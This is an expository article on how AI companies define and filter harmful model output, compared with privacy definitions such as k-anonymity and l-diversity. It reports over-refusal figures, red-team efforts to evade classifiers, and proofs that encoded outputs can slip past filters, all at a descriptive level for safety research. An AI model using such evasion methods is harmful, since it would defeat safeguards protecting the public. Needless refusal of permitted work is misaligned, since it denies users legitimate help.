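# Syntactic and Semantic Definitions of Harmful AI Output, and What Privacy Research Teaches About Them

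## What a syntactic and a semantic definition of harm each say

Some answers from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could help a person do harm. Companies that run these models need a definition of harmful output to train them and to test whether the training worked. Such definitions are broadly of two kinds. A syntactic definition is a test that an inspector can carry out on the output alone. A semantic definition limits what someone can learn or do after receiving the output, compared with a stated situation in which they did not receive it. Both terms come from research on data privacy, where statisticians and computer scientists have worked for decades on the similar problem of publishing useful tables about a population without exposing the people in them.

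A common insecticide blocks an enzyme that normally clears away a nerve signal, so the signal does not stop. A student who reads an explanation of this can answer an exam question. A farmer who reads it may recognise the first signs of poisoning in a worker and call a doctor sooner. A would-be poisoner may learn nothing, having read the same thing in an encyclopedia, or may find the one fact that a plan still lacked. A syntactic definition tests only the text, so its verdict must be the same for all three readers, whereas the verdict under a semantic definition depends on who is reading, what they already knew and what else they could have consulted.

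*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how large such differences can be. The researchers collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions about health and personal finance, and had another model, OpenAI's o3, rate their safety on a seven-point scale. For a generic user, o3 rated the answers at about 5, "safe". When it was given the profile of a highly vulnerable user, someone with several compounding problems such as debt, chronic illness and isolation, it rated the same answers at about 3, "somewhat unsafe". For users of low vulnerability, the rating stayed at 5 or rose towards 6. The drop for highly vulnerable users appeared in answers from all three models and in both subjects. However, the researchers did not validate o3's ratings against a large set of human ones, and nobody acted on the advice, so the ratings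 are a model's judgement of risk and not a measure of actual injury or loss.

### Surface rules, content rules and limits on the recipient

Safety rules for language models fall on three levels. A surface rule tests the form of a text. For example, a filter might block any answer that contains a slur on its list. A similar filter would block the insecticide explanation if the chemical's name were on its list, regardless of what the sentence around the name meant.

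A content rule tests the meaning of a single text. Usually a program called a classifier, often a language model, applies the rule by sorting texts into allowed and disallowed. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the content rule that OpenAI adopted for GPT-5. OpenAI had previously trained its models to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse, and the results were brittle: o3 refused one question and fully answered another that asked for the same technical information. The newer policy applies to the answer instead, and forbids any that would "materially lower the barrier" to harmful action. During training, one model scores each answer for compliance with the policy and another scores it for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product of the two scores, so an answer that plainly breaks the policy gets no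 reward, however helpful it is.

*WildSEEK* (2026), an evaluation of how models handle information-seeking questions, uses similar language in its grading rubric. For dual-use information, meaning information useful for both legitimate and harmful ends, an answer fails if a harmful actor is "measurably closer to their goal" after reading it. Like OpenAI's definition, this is a content rule in semantic wording. The grader decides from the answer's level of detail (specific chemicals, partial recipes, working code) whether a harmful actor would have come closer, without measuring anyone's progress or specifying who the actor is or what they knew before.

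The gap between the wording and the check matters when a grader passes an answer because it contains no operational detail. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a study of dual-use prompts, reports that abstract answers can still expose useful mechanisms and weak points. Such answers help some readers more than others.

To limit what a recipient can learn or do, a definition has to describe the recipient. *InferPriv* (2026) does this for a narrow case, in which an assistant with a memory of its user's health, finances and habits replies to an outsider on the user's behalf. The outsider has ordinary background knowledge and may draw conclusions, but is not hostile and does not craft questions to extract secrets. Any sensitive attribute that the outsider infers from the reply counts as a violation, even if the reply only implies it. Suppose the assistant declines a dinner invitation because the user has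 to keep their blood sugar steady. A filter that looks for the names of diseases would let the reply through, but most people who read it would suspect diabetes.

### Two meanings of "semantic"

Researchers in AI safety and in privacy use the words "syntactic" and "semantic" differently. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes censorship as a function f that returns a string x unchanged if x belongs to a set P of permissible strings, and otherwise returns some permissible string, such as a refusal. The constraint that determines P can be "syntactic", for example that the text contains no slur from a given set, or "semantic", for example that it gives no instructions for illegal activities. The paper calls enforcing a constraint on meaning "semantic censorship".

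A privacy researcher would call both constraints syntactic. The function f decides whether a string belongs to P, and its only input is that string, not what the reader knows or has seen elsewhere. *A Framework for Extracting Semantic Guarantees from Privacy* (2012) defines syntactic privacy definitions as those that restrict the format of an algorithm's output. By the handier criterion in Damien Desfontaines's PhD thesis, *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a definition is syntactic if one can check it just by looking at the output. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) uses the words slightly differently, with "syntactic" referring to the structure of data and "semantic" to their meaning. Below, both words have the privacy sense, so a content rule counts as syntactic even though it concerns meaning.

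| Level | Example | Name in Glukhov and colleagues | Name in privacy research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface rule | No slur from a given list | Syntactic | Syntactic |
| Content rule | No instructions for illegal activities | Semantic | Syntactic |
| Limit on the recipient | An outsider cannot infer the user's illness | Outside their definition | Semantic |

Privacy researchers make the distinction there because the same output can be revealing or harmless depending on the procedure that produced it. Desfontaines illustrates this with a deliberately absurd program, which can be built for any test of published datasets from any three datasets that pass it. The program publishes the first dataset if a person named Camille is in the records and has HIV, the second if Camille is in the records and does not have HIV, and the third if Camille is not in the records. Every possible output passes the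 test, but anyone who knows how the program works learns Camille's diagnosis.

*Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations* (Cohen, Altman and colleagues, 2024) describes the reverse case. A program that prints "Alice is tall" whatever data it receives seems to disclose something personal, but it discloses nothing about the data, as long as nobody used Alice's record to write it. Desfontaines concedes that nobody would publish data with Camille's program, but there are less contrived loopholes. The privacy rule k-anonymity requires each record in a released table to match at least k−1 others, and *Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025) points out that a publisher of artificial data can satisfy it by copying every true record k times.

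### The parts of a semantic definition

A semantic definition has more parts than a test of a text, and one example contains nearly all of them. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2025), in *Overview and Fundamental Techniques*, imagine a company that announces an average salary of $500,000 for its 25 employees, hires Rick, and then announces a new average of $505,000. Anyone can then calculate Rick's salary as 26 × $505,000 − 25 × $500,000 = $630,000.

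The *mechanism* is the procedure, often randomised, that turns data or a request into a release or an answer. Here it is the calculation of the average; for a chatbot it is the model and its filters. The *adversary* is the person or program whose gain in knowledge or ability the definition is meant to limit, here somebody curious about Rick's pay. The adversary need not be malicious, and the outsider in *InferPriv* counts as one. *Auxiliary information* is whatever the adversary knows from other sources, such as the fact that Rick was the only new employee. It can be cheap to obtain. Fioretto and colleagues recount that in 1997 Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, spent $20 to find the governor of Massachusetts in a set of medical records without names by comparing it with a list of voters.

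The *prior* and the *posterior* are the adversary's beliefs before and after seeing the release, written as probabilities. Before the second announcement the adversary might think any salary between $300,000 and $800,000 possible for Rick; afterwards only $630,000 remains. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, express this step with Bayes' rule. Let b(x) be the prior probability that the true database is x, let A be the mechanism and let t be the output that the adversary sees. The posterior probability of x is then

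b′(x | t) = Pr[A(x) = t] · b(x) / ( Σ_z Pr[A(z) = t] · b(z) ),

where the sum runs over every database z that might be the true one. A plain average involves no chance, so Pr[A(x) = t] equals 1 for databases with that average and 0 for all others. Since the adversary already knows what the other 25 earn in total, the zeros eliminate every salary for Rick except one. Had the company added random noise to its figure, many databases could have produced the same output, and the adversary's belief would have stayed spread over a range.

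*Composition* concerns whether a guarantee still holds when someone combines several releases or answers. Each of the company's averages looks innocuous, but together they reveal an exact salary. *Post-processing* is anything done to a release afterwards without access to the original data, such as charting the averages or translating a chatbot's answer into French. Cohen and colleagues state the principle that if a person can compute B from the output of A alone, B cannot reveal more than A did. The subtraction that exposes Rick is post-processing of the two announcements together, so a separate guarantee for each announcement is of little use to him.

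The *baseline* is the situation with which a definition compares the effect of a release. For Rick, a natural baseline is a second announcement that leaves out his salary. Kasiviswanathan and Smith similarly compare the adversary's posterior with the one the adversary would have reached if a fixed default value had replaced one person's data, and they count privacy as breached if the two differ by much. For a language model, the baseline might be a world without the model, in which the would-be poisoner still has a library and a search engine. The insecticide explanation adds almost nothing relative to that baseline, but it adds everything it contains if the baseline is a reader with no other source.

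### From encryption to AI safety

Definitions of this kind began in cryptography. Kasiviswanathan and Smith use "semantic" for definitions that deal directly with an adversary's knowledge, and trace the word to the semantic security of encryption. In *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984), Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed a scheme in which whatever an adversary can efficiently compute about a message from its encrypted form, the adversary can also efficiently compute without the encrypted form.

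Earlier public-key schemes aimed to make the whole message hard to recover, but partial facts about it could still leak. Goldwasser and Micali give the example of a card game played over the telephone, where leaking a card's suit or colour would invalidate the game even if the card itself stayed secret. They randomised encryption, using coin tosses to select one of many possible encodings for each bit of a message. If a certain problem in number theory is hard, as they assume, an adversary with limited computing power who holds the ciphertext can guess no property of the message better than one who has never seen the ciphertext. This guarantee is a property of the encryption procedure, so nobody could establish it by looking at a ciphertext and finding it well scrambled.

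Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose applying a lesson from privacy research to AI safety. They distinguish a "security adversary", who succeeds when the model produces a text from a forbidden set, from an "inferential adversary", who succeeds by becoming more confident of a forbidden answer, even if every text from the model was permissible. In their account, early anonymisation removed names and made records look alike, but it failed because people could combine the remaining attributes with each other and with outside sources. Differential privacy then bounded the additional risk that a release brings to any one person. They argue that filtering a model's direct responses repeats the early mistake, and they hope for a similar change in AI safety.

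A definition can borrow the formal style of cryptography without making that change. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) defines security as a game against an adversary with stated capabilities, but harmlessness within the game is a predicate, a true-or-false test of the result.

One reason to keep such tests is that they are practical to run. A computer can compare an answer with a word list almost instantly, and a classifier can apply a content rule, if imperfectly, to every answer a model gives. Verifying a limit on learning is harder, because a provider has to make assumptions about what adversaries already believe and consider every combination of questions they might ask. Glukhov and colleagues define a guarantee that covers the worst case over both, and they conclude that effective defences of this kind will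 inevitably make the model less useful to ordinary users. Whether a definition is worth guaranteeing is therefore a separate question from whether anyone can check it.

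## Judging one output at a time: word lists, classifiers and their limits

The simplest way to test an output is to check it against a word list and either allow or forbid it. Anyone who has the list can predict the result, and two inspectors who apply it correctly will reach the same result. The mistakes are also easy to predict. A list that blocks the insecticide explanation will still allow a threat made in ordinary words.

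A provider could list the texts a model may return instead of those it may not, an option Glukhov and colleagues consider. Nothing unexpected could then reach a user, but the model would work as a large lookup table. A test that lets the model write new sentences has to judge what they mean.

### Classifiers with a written policy

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, trains its classifiers from what it calls a constitution, a set of rules about which content to block and which to allow. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company changed one of these classifiers. Staff rewrote the constitution to exempt more harmless uses, asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it still reacted to harmful and dual-use requests.

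Anthropic's published cybersecurity policy sorts uses of its models into four grades. *Prohibited use*, such as writing ransomware, helps attackers far more than defenders. *High-risk dual use* includes penetration testing, in which specialists, with the owner's permission, break into a system to find its weaknesses. *Low-risk dual use* includes listing the services that an organisation exposes to the internet, and *benign use* includes debugging and installing security updates. The classifiers for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, are meant to block all prohibited and high-risk requests and, as a precaution, a large fraction of low-risk ones.

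Anthropic acknowledges that a legitimate penetration test differs from a harmful one in who does the work and under what authorisation. A classifier cannot establish either from the text, so for now it blocks both kinds of test. The high-risk grade also includes finding software flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find. This part of the content rule depends on a comparison with a baseline, so if a competitor released a stronger model, the policy could allow the same answer that it forbids today.

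Sometimes even the meaning of an answer depends on the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic's earlier classifiers, which checked questions and answers separately, missed some harmful answers that made sense only alongside the question. They built an "exchange classifier" that reads the two together, and asked testers to look for ways past both systems. They counted a serious failure whenever one technique drew detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The older system had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries and the new one had 2 in 226,000, roughly half the rate. An exchange classifier still has no information about what the person already knew or could look up elsewhere, so it remains a content rule.

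### Grading how much an answer helps

With only two verdicts available, a model must either answer a question about car thieves' methods or refuse it. OpenAI's safe-completion training adds a third option, a broad overview of commonly known methods. Yuan and colleagues first train the model on examples of full answers, general answers without operational detail, and refusals that give a reason and suggest alternatives. In the next stage, the reward is the response's helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score. Suppose detailed instructions score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, an overview scores 0.6 and 1, and a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1. The rewards are then 0.09, 0.6 and 0.1, so training pushes the model towards the overview.

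The policy judges whether an answer would meaningfully help a wrongdoer by considering several kinds of help, including step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, sensitive data and ideas. The policy makes one exception to its focus on the answer. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should decline to give even general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

The researchers compared GPT-5 Thinking, which had this training, with o3, which had learned to comply or refuse. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic, GPT-5 Thinking's share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher for dual-use requests and 10 points higher for malicious ones, and its safe answers were more helpful. Because these models differ in much besides their safety training, the researchers also trained two models that differed only in that training. In this comparison, the new method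 improved safety mostly on dual-use requests and did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit activities, but its answers were more helpful throughout.

GPT-5's unsafe answers were also less harmful than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, a grading model put 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers and 42.7% of o3's in the two most harmful of four categories. In a separate comparison on illicit behaviour, human reviewers, who had not seen OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of GPT-5's answers and 85% of o3's as safe. They found GPT-5's answer more helpful in 56% of pairs and o3's in 32%.

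All of these are ratings of texts. The grader that sorted unsafe answers by harm had to estimate how likely real-world harm was, and nobody checked its estimates against what readers did. Grading distinguishes more levels of harm than a choice between allowed and forbidden, but it uses the same information. Later research has kept to this approach. *ALTSTEER (2026)* describes a general move from bare refusals towards safe and informative answers, and aims to make refusals more constructive.

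### Error rates in use

A classifier can miss a harmful text or flag a harmless one. Flagging harmless texts leads to over-refusal, the refusal of legitimate requests. Most classifiers produce a score, and the provider chooses the threshold above which a text counts as forbidden. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful texts but also flags more harmless ones.

Anthropic's published figures for over-refusal vary widely. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a first generation of classifiers that added refusals in 0.38% of 5,000 sampled conversations and increased computation by 23.7%. Cunningham and colleagues ran a later system silently on real traffic, and it flagged only 0.05%. Both systems covered only weapons capable of mass casualties. The classifiers for Fable 5 also cover cybersecurity and much more of biology, and they block many more harmless requests.

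Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block to miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic deliberately made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and at launch the classifiers blocked almost all biology requests. A blocked request goes to a less capable Claude model, so the user usually still gets an answer, though a worse one. Anthropic revised the biology rules in August 2026, which reduced these diversions by about 85%, but questions in virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered them.

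The effect was largest in the subjects that the classifiers covered. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports an independent test, run before the August revision, on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18%, but counting refusals as failures lowered its score to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. Unrelated work can also suffer. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) cites Anthropic's own figures for the next version, Fable 5.1, which lost about five points on a test of command-line tasks because of cybersecurity safeguards, although the tasks had no cybersecurity content.

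Anthropic says Fable 5's safeguards are added to the underlying model, but the trade-off also appears in models' own behaviour. In tests of its coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused legitimate ones more often. However, improving one side of the trade-off does not always worsen the other. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wide safety margin because the model has stronger cybersecurity skills, yet reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch.

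Detection rates are harder to obtain, because a provider would need a representative set of harmful requests, and people who send such requests do not label them. *Redeploying Fable 5* gives a recent figure for a single technique, which researchers at Amazon had found could make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in routine coding. The classifier may do better or worse against other techniques.

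The same episode shows that a text can break a rule without adding to anyone's abilities. Anthropic repeated the work with less capable models that were already available, including some from other companies, and those models found the same flaws. By the company's account, the safeguards should have blocked the text, but it would have given an attacker nothing that other models could not supply. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Still, a semantic definition would require this comparison with what other models can supply, and the classifier could not have made it.

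### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. It flags 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so just under 2% of its flags are correct.

In general, let π be the share of requests that are harmful, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate. The share of flags that are right is

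d·π / ( d·π + a·(1 − π) ).

When π is tiny, the false-alarm rate affects this result far more than the detection rate does, as these variations on the example show.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.5% | 95 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 99 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 95% | 0.05% | 95 | about 500 | 16% |
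| 95% | 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

The acceptable error rate depends on what happens after a flag. In the first case, a provider that reported every flagged request to the police would report more than fifty harmless requests for each harmful one. If a flag only sends the question to a weaker model, the same classifier may be acceptable, because 99.5% of harmless requests go through uninterrupted.

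The arithmetic also helps to explain a design that Cunningham and colleagues use. A classifier that needs little compute checks all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a more accurate one, which makes the decision. If that 10% contains nearly all the harmful requests in the example, the second classifier receives about 100 harmful requests in 100,000 instead of 100 in a million, so they are ten times as common. The first classifier's many false alarms use some computing time but do not interrupt anyone.

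### Harmful programs and harmful codes

Better training may lower both error rates, but Glukhov and colleagues argue that no amount of training would make a content rule exact. They give one argument about programs and another about codes.

Language models write software, and a provider may want to forbid a program because of what it does. Programs can be modelled as Turing machines, idealised computers with unlimited memory that can carry out any algorithm. Let ⟨M⟩ be the text of a program M, and let L(M), the set of inputs that M accepts, represent its behaviour. A filter must read ⟨M⟩ and decide whether the provider permits L(M). H. G. Rice published a theorem in 1953 showing that no algorithm can decide this correctly for every program, unless the provider permits every behaviour or none.

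Suppose a program runs a calculation and does something forbidden only if the calculation ends. To classify this program correctly, a filter must work out whether the calculation ends. The calculation could be anything, so a perfect filter could determine, for any calculation, whether it ends. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that.

Glukhov and colleagues point out that real computers have limited memory and models read and write texts of limited length, so Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to them. They take the theorem as a sign that the problem is hard in practice, and cite the long struggle to detect computer viruses. The theorem also allows a cautious filter that blocks every program it cannot prove harmless. Such a filter never lets a harmful program through, but it blocks some harmless ones, and some over-refusal would remain however much the filter improved.

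The argument about codes does apply to texts of limited length. Its premise is that encrypted instructions for tax fraud are still harmful if the reader can decrypt them. Glukhov and colleagues therefore require that if a text is forbidden, any re-encoding of it that the recipient knows how to reverse is forbidden too. They assume that the model can apply any re-encoding a user describes, and that the filter has no information about which ones the user can reverse. They prove that under these conditions the filter must permit either every text or none.

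The proof is by contradiction, and a single pair of texts is enough to show how it works:

1. Suppose that P contains some texts but not all. Then there is a permitted text a and a forbidden text b.
2. Let g be the re-encoding that swaps a and b and leaves every other text alone. It is reversible, since swapping twice restores the original.
3. When the filter sees a, the model may have started from b and applied g, and the recipient may know how to reverse g.
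4. Because b is forbidden, a must then be forbidden as well. But a was permitted, which is a contradiction.

So a filter that wants to be consistent has to allow everything or forbid everything, including the message "I am unable to answer".

The proof's weak point is that it allows any decoder. If a is a weather report and b is a recipe for a poison, someone who knows that this report stands for this recipe already has the recipe, so the report teaches them nothing. A definition that compared the reader's knowledge before and after reading it would count the report as harmless. Glukhov and colleagues recognise that a real attacker would need a re-encoding that works without knowing the answer beforehand. Ordinary encryption meets that requirement, so the difficulty is real, but it is narrower than "everything or nothing" suggests.

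The proof starts from a requirement that depends on the recipient as well as the text, since the same string is harmful if the recipient has the decoder and harmless otherwise. The theorem therefore shows that a test of the text alone cannot enforce a definition of harm that depends on the recipient. It does not show that such a test is inadequate for a provider that only wants to keep certain readable texts off its service.

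The authors also doubted that the models of 2023 could apply every re-encoding reliably, although they expected tools for running code to help. Cunningham and colleagues later measured how much evading a filter can worsen a model's answers. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of the GPQA Diamond questions correctly, but 49% when the researchers used one evasion technique and 32.3% with another. The large difference between the two techniques worried the researchers, because it suggests that someone could find one that reduces accuracy less.

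The strict result also does not cover filters that consider the question along with the answer, or filters that read a model's internal activity. The system that Cunningham and colleagues built does both. For filters that consider the question, Glukhov and colleagues expect other difficulties to remain, including the problem of programs and the possibility that users combine several permitted answers.

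*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on filters that applies even when the filter is given both the question and the answer. For every language model, there is a second model of similar speed whose outputs are harmful by some standard, but which no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's outputs. The proof assumes that there are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to make but take a set amount of computing to solve.

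### What filters can still do

This theorem shows that such a model and such a standard of harm can exist, but leaves open whether any model in use resembles them. Ball and colleagues observe that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise, so their result matters where even a careful judge would struggle, as with a complicated business plan that quietly excludes certain clients. They concede that the model they construct for a companion theorem on filtering questions may behave in a contrived way, but warn that contrived weaknesses have become real before. In 2016 a thief stole more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network through a flaw that had once seemed only theoretical. Other researchers avoid the problem by doing without a test for harm. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) explains that consensus sampling limits the risk from a group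 of models without defining what a safe response is.

A filter can be worth having for a provider even if someone can defeat it. Anthropic says that making any model fully resistant to evasion is probably impossible, but defends its classifiers by arguing that they make evasion slow and expensive. The tests by Cunningham and colleagues support this. Against the older classifiers, testers found four techniques that worked on all eight questions about weapons, after an average of 27 self-reported hours. Against the exchange classifier, they found one, which took 100 hours. Against the final system, they spent over 1,700 hours without finding one that drew answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. Outside the organised tests, however, experts defeated an intermediate version with much effort and automated tools.

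Delays of this kind probably stop most people who try out of curiosity or anger. They are less reassuring against a government weapons programme, which can pay for thousands of hours of skilled work. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical programmes. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety measures could keep up.

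Output tests are practical to run, and they need less computation than they used to. Cunningham and colleagues cut the computation their exchange classifier needs by a factor of more than 40 by adding a first stage that reuses calculations the language model has already made. Outsiders can also audit output tests by applying the written policy to a sample of answers and comparing verdicts. A provider can enforce the tests immediately by stopping an answer before anyone reads it, without finding out who the reader is.

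When it matters who reads an output, a provider can check identity separately. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model offered under two names. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is for organisations that apply for access to do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research. Anthropic examines the applicants because it cannot tell from the text of a request who sent it.

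Output tests suit content that is harmful in itself. Racial abuse hurts the person who receives it, even if they could have found the same words on another website. It teaches them little and helps with no legitimate task, so a classifier that detects the abuse has detected most of the harm. Output tests work less well for biology. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A drug developer and a poisoner could use the same description of how to isolate those components, so the text alone doesn't show whether it will be used for harm.

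## How k-anonymity works and how it fails

Publishers of data, such as a hospital sharing patient records with researchers, also have to judge a release without knowing who will read it or what else those readers know. For a long time, the usual precaution was to delete names, addresses and social security numbers. In 1998, Samarati and Sweeney showed in *Protecting Privacy when Disclosing Information* that the remaining details can often still identify people. On one city's list of 54,805 voters, 12% had a birth date that no other voter shared. Birth date and sex were unique for 29%, birth date and five-digit ZIP code for 69%, and birth date and full postal code for 97%.

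Medical records without names often still contain ZIP code, sex and date of birth, so anyone with the voter list can match the two. *k-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) describes records covering about 135,000 Massachusetts state employees and their families. The state's insurance commission believed the records were anonymous and had sold a copy to industry. Sweeney found the governor's records by matching them to the Cambridge voter list. Six voters, including the governor, had his birth date. Three of them were men, and he was the only one in his ZIP code. From census figures, Sweeney estimated that ZIP code, sex and date of birth were probably enough to single out 87% of people in the United States.

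A set of attributes that outsiders could look up and use in this way is called a *quasi-identifier*. Samarati and Sweeney wanted every combination of quasi-identifier values in a release to fit at least k people in the outside world, where the publisher chooses k. No publisher could check this directly, because it would need every list that a reader might hold, so Samarati and Sweeney replaced this requirement with a condition on the table. A table is *k-anonymous* if every record matches at least k−1 others on the quasi-identifier. This guarantees the original requirement if each person has only one record and the quasi-identifier includes everything that outsiders can look up, since k matching people in the table are also k matching people in the world.

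### Anonymising a table of six patients

Suppose a hospital wants to publish the following records with k = 3, and treats ZIP code, age and sex as the quasi-identifier.

| Patient | ZIP code | Age | Sex | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02138 | 31 | F | Diabetes |
| 2 | 02139 | 36 | F | Diabetes |
| 3 | 02139 | 38 | M | Diabetes |
| 4 | 02141 | 52 | M | Flu |
| 5 | 02142 | 55 | F | Asthma |
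| 6 | 02142 | 58 | M | Diabetes |

The hospital can *generalise* a value, which means replacing it with a broader one, or *suppress* it, which means removing it.

1. The hospital deletes the names. All six ages differ, so every record is still unique.
2. It generalises ages to decades. Patients 1 to 3 are now in their thirties and patients 4 to 6 in their fifties, but ZIP code and sex still distinguish everyone.
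3. It removes the last digit of the ZIP code. Patients 1 and 2 now match, and so do patients 4 and 6. Patients 3 and 5 still match nobody.
4. It suppresses sex, which leaves two groups of three.

| Patients | ZIP code | Age | Sex | Diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0213* | 30–39 | * | Diabetes, diabetes, diabetes |
| 4, 5, 6 | 0214* | 50–59 | * | Flu, asthma, diabetes |

The published version would have six separate rows and no patient numbers. Someone using a voter list to find patient 2 would find three rows that fit and have a one-in-three chance of picking hers.

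The hospital could also have suppressed every value, but the result would have been useless. Samarati and Sweeney therefore recommend a *minimal* generalisation, which distorts the data no more than k requires. They criticise an earlier program, Datafly, for sometimes generalising too much.

The method depends on the publisher choosing the right quasi-identifier. Sweeney states this as an assumption and concedes that a publisher cannot always know what each recipient knows. Contracts and policies would have to cover mistakes in that choice.

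### Groups that share a diagnosis

A neighbour who knows that patient 2 is 36, lives in 02139 and was in the hospital can learn her diagnosis without identifying her row, because all three rows that fit her list the same one. Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues call this a homogeneity attack in *ℓ-Diversity*. It also works on Sweeney's own eleven-row example of a 2-anonymous table, where two matching records both list hypertension and another two both list chest pain.

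Machanavajjhala and colleagues estimate how often a group would reveal its members' diagnosis in a table of 60,000 people with k = 5 and three possible diagnoses. If the diagnoses are equally common and unrelated to the quasi-identifier, the chance that all five people in a group have the same diagnosis is 3 × (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 81. About 148 of the 12,000 groups would then reveal the diagnosis of everyone in them, about 740 people in total.

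A group with mixed diagnoses can also reveal a patient's diagnosis if the reader knows something about the disease. "ℓ-Diversity: Privacy Beyond k-Anonymity" gives the example of Umeko, a 21-year-old Japanese woman in a group of four patients, two with heart disease and two with a viral infection. A reader who knows that heart disease is very rare among Japanese people will conclude that Umeko almost certainly has the infection.

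Machanavajjhala and colleagues derive a formula for what such a reader should believe. Let n(s) be the number of people in the group with diagnosis s. Let r(s) be how common s is among people with the target's exact attributes, divided by how common it is among everyone who fits the group's broader description. The posterior probability that the target has diagnosis s is

n(s) · r(s) / ( Σ_u n(u) · r(u) ),

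where the sum runs over all possible diagnoses u. Suppose heart disease is a tenth as common among people like Umeko as among people who fit her group in general, while viral infections are equally common in both. The probability that Umeko has the infection is then 2 / (2 + 0.2), or about 91%. In a group with only one diagnosis, the formula gives 100% whatever the reader knew before.

Ideally, they write, this posterior would be close to what the reader believed before publication. That would be a semantic definition, but they judge it impractical. A publisher rarely knows how common each disease is among every kind of person, and does not know how much the reader knows. Some knowledge is not statistical, as when a patient's son mentions that his father does not have diabetes. Readers also know different things, so a publisher would have to consider every reader.

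They proposed a test of the table instead. A table is *ℓ-diverse* if every group contains at least ℓ "well-represented" values of the sensitive attribute, here the diagnosis. The simplest version counts distinct values. A stricter version uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the values are spread, and requires

−Σ_s p(s) log p(s) ≥ log ℓ

in every group, where p(s) is the share of the group with diagnosis s. A reader who wants to be certain about someone must rule out at least ℓ−1 diagnoses, so the publisher can demand more of the reader by raising ℓ, without knowing which facts the reader has.

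The hospital can give each group two distinct diagnoses by grouping its patients by sex.

| Patients | ZIP code | Age | Sex | Diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 5 | 021** | * | F | Diabetes, diabetes, asthma |
| 3, 4, 6 | 021** | * | M | Diabetes, flu, diabetes |

The neighbour can now infer only a two-in-three probability that patient 2 has diabetes, but researchers can no longer study how diagnoses vary with age. The stricter version would make the data even less useful to them. Each group has an entropy of 0.64, below the 0.69 that ℓ = 2 requires, and the hospital could meet the requirement only by merging all six patients into one group.

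### Diverse groups that still inform

*t-Closeness* (Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian, 2007) showed that a diverse group can still reveal a great deal about its members. The paper imagines test results for a virus from 10,000 people, of whom 1% are positive. A group with equal numbers of positive and negative results passes any version of ℓ-diversity with ℓ = 2. But a reader who knows someone is in that group will raise their estimate of the chance that the person is infected from 1% to 50%. In a group with 49 positive results and one negative, the estimate rises to 98%. That group is exactly as diverse as one with 49 negative results and one positive, because ℓ-diversity ignores which result is more common.

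The rule can also forbid harmless tables. A group with only negative results breaks the rule, although few people would mind revealing a result they share with 99% of the population. Since every group needs a positive result and there are only 100, the publisher can form at most 100 groups and has to blur the data heavily.

A third problem is that different values can mean nearly the same thing. If the people in a group have gastric ulcers, gastritis or stomach cancer, the group contains three diagnoses, but a reader still learns that everyone in it has a stomach disease. Li and colleagues tested this on 30,162 census records, with occupation as the sensitive attribute. They sorted the 14 occupations into three classes of similar jobs and generated all 21 minimal tables that satisfied entropy ℓ-diversity with ℓ = 2. In 13 of these tables, at least one group had jobs from only one class. In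 one table, a reader could infer the class of 916 people.

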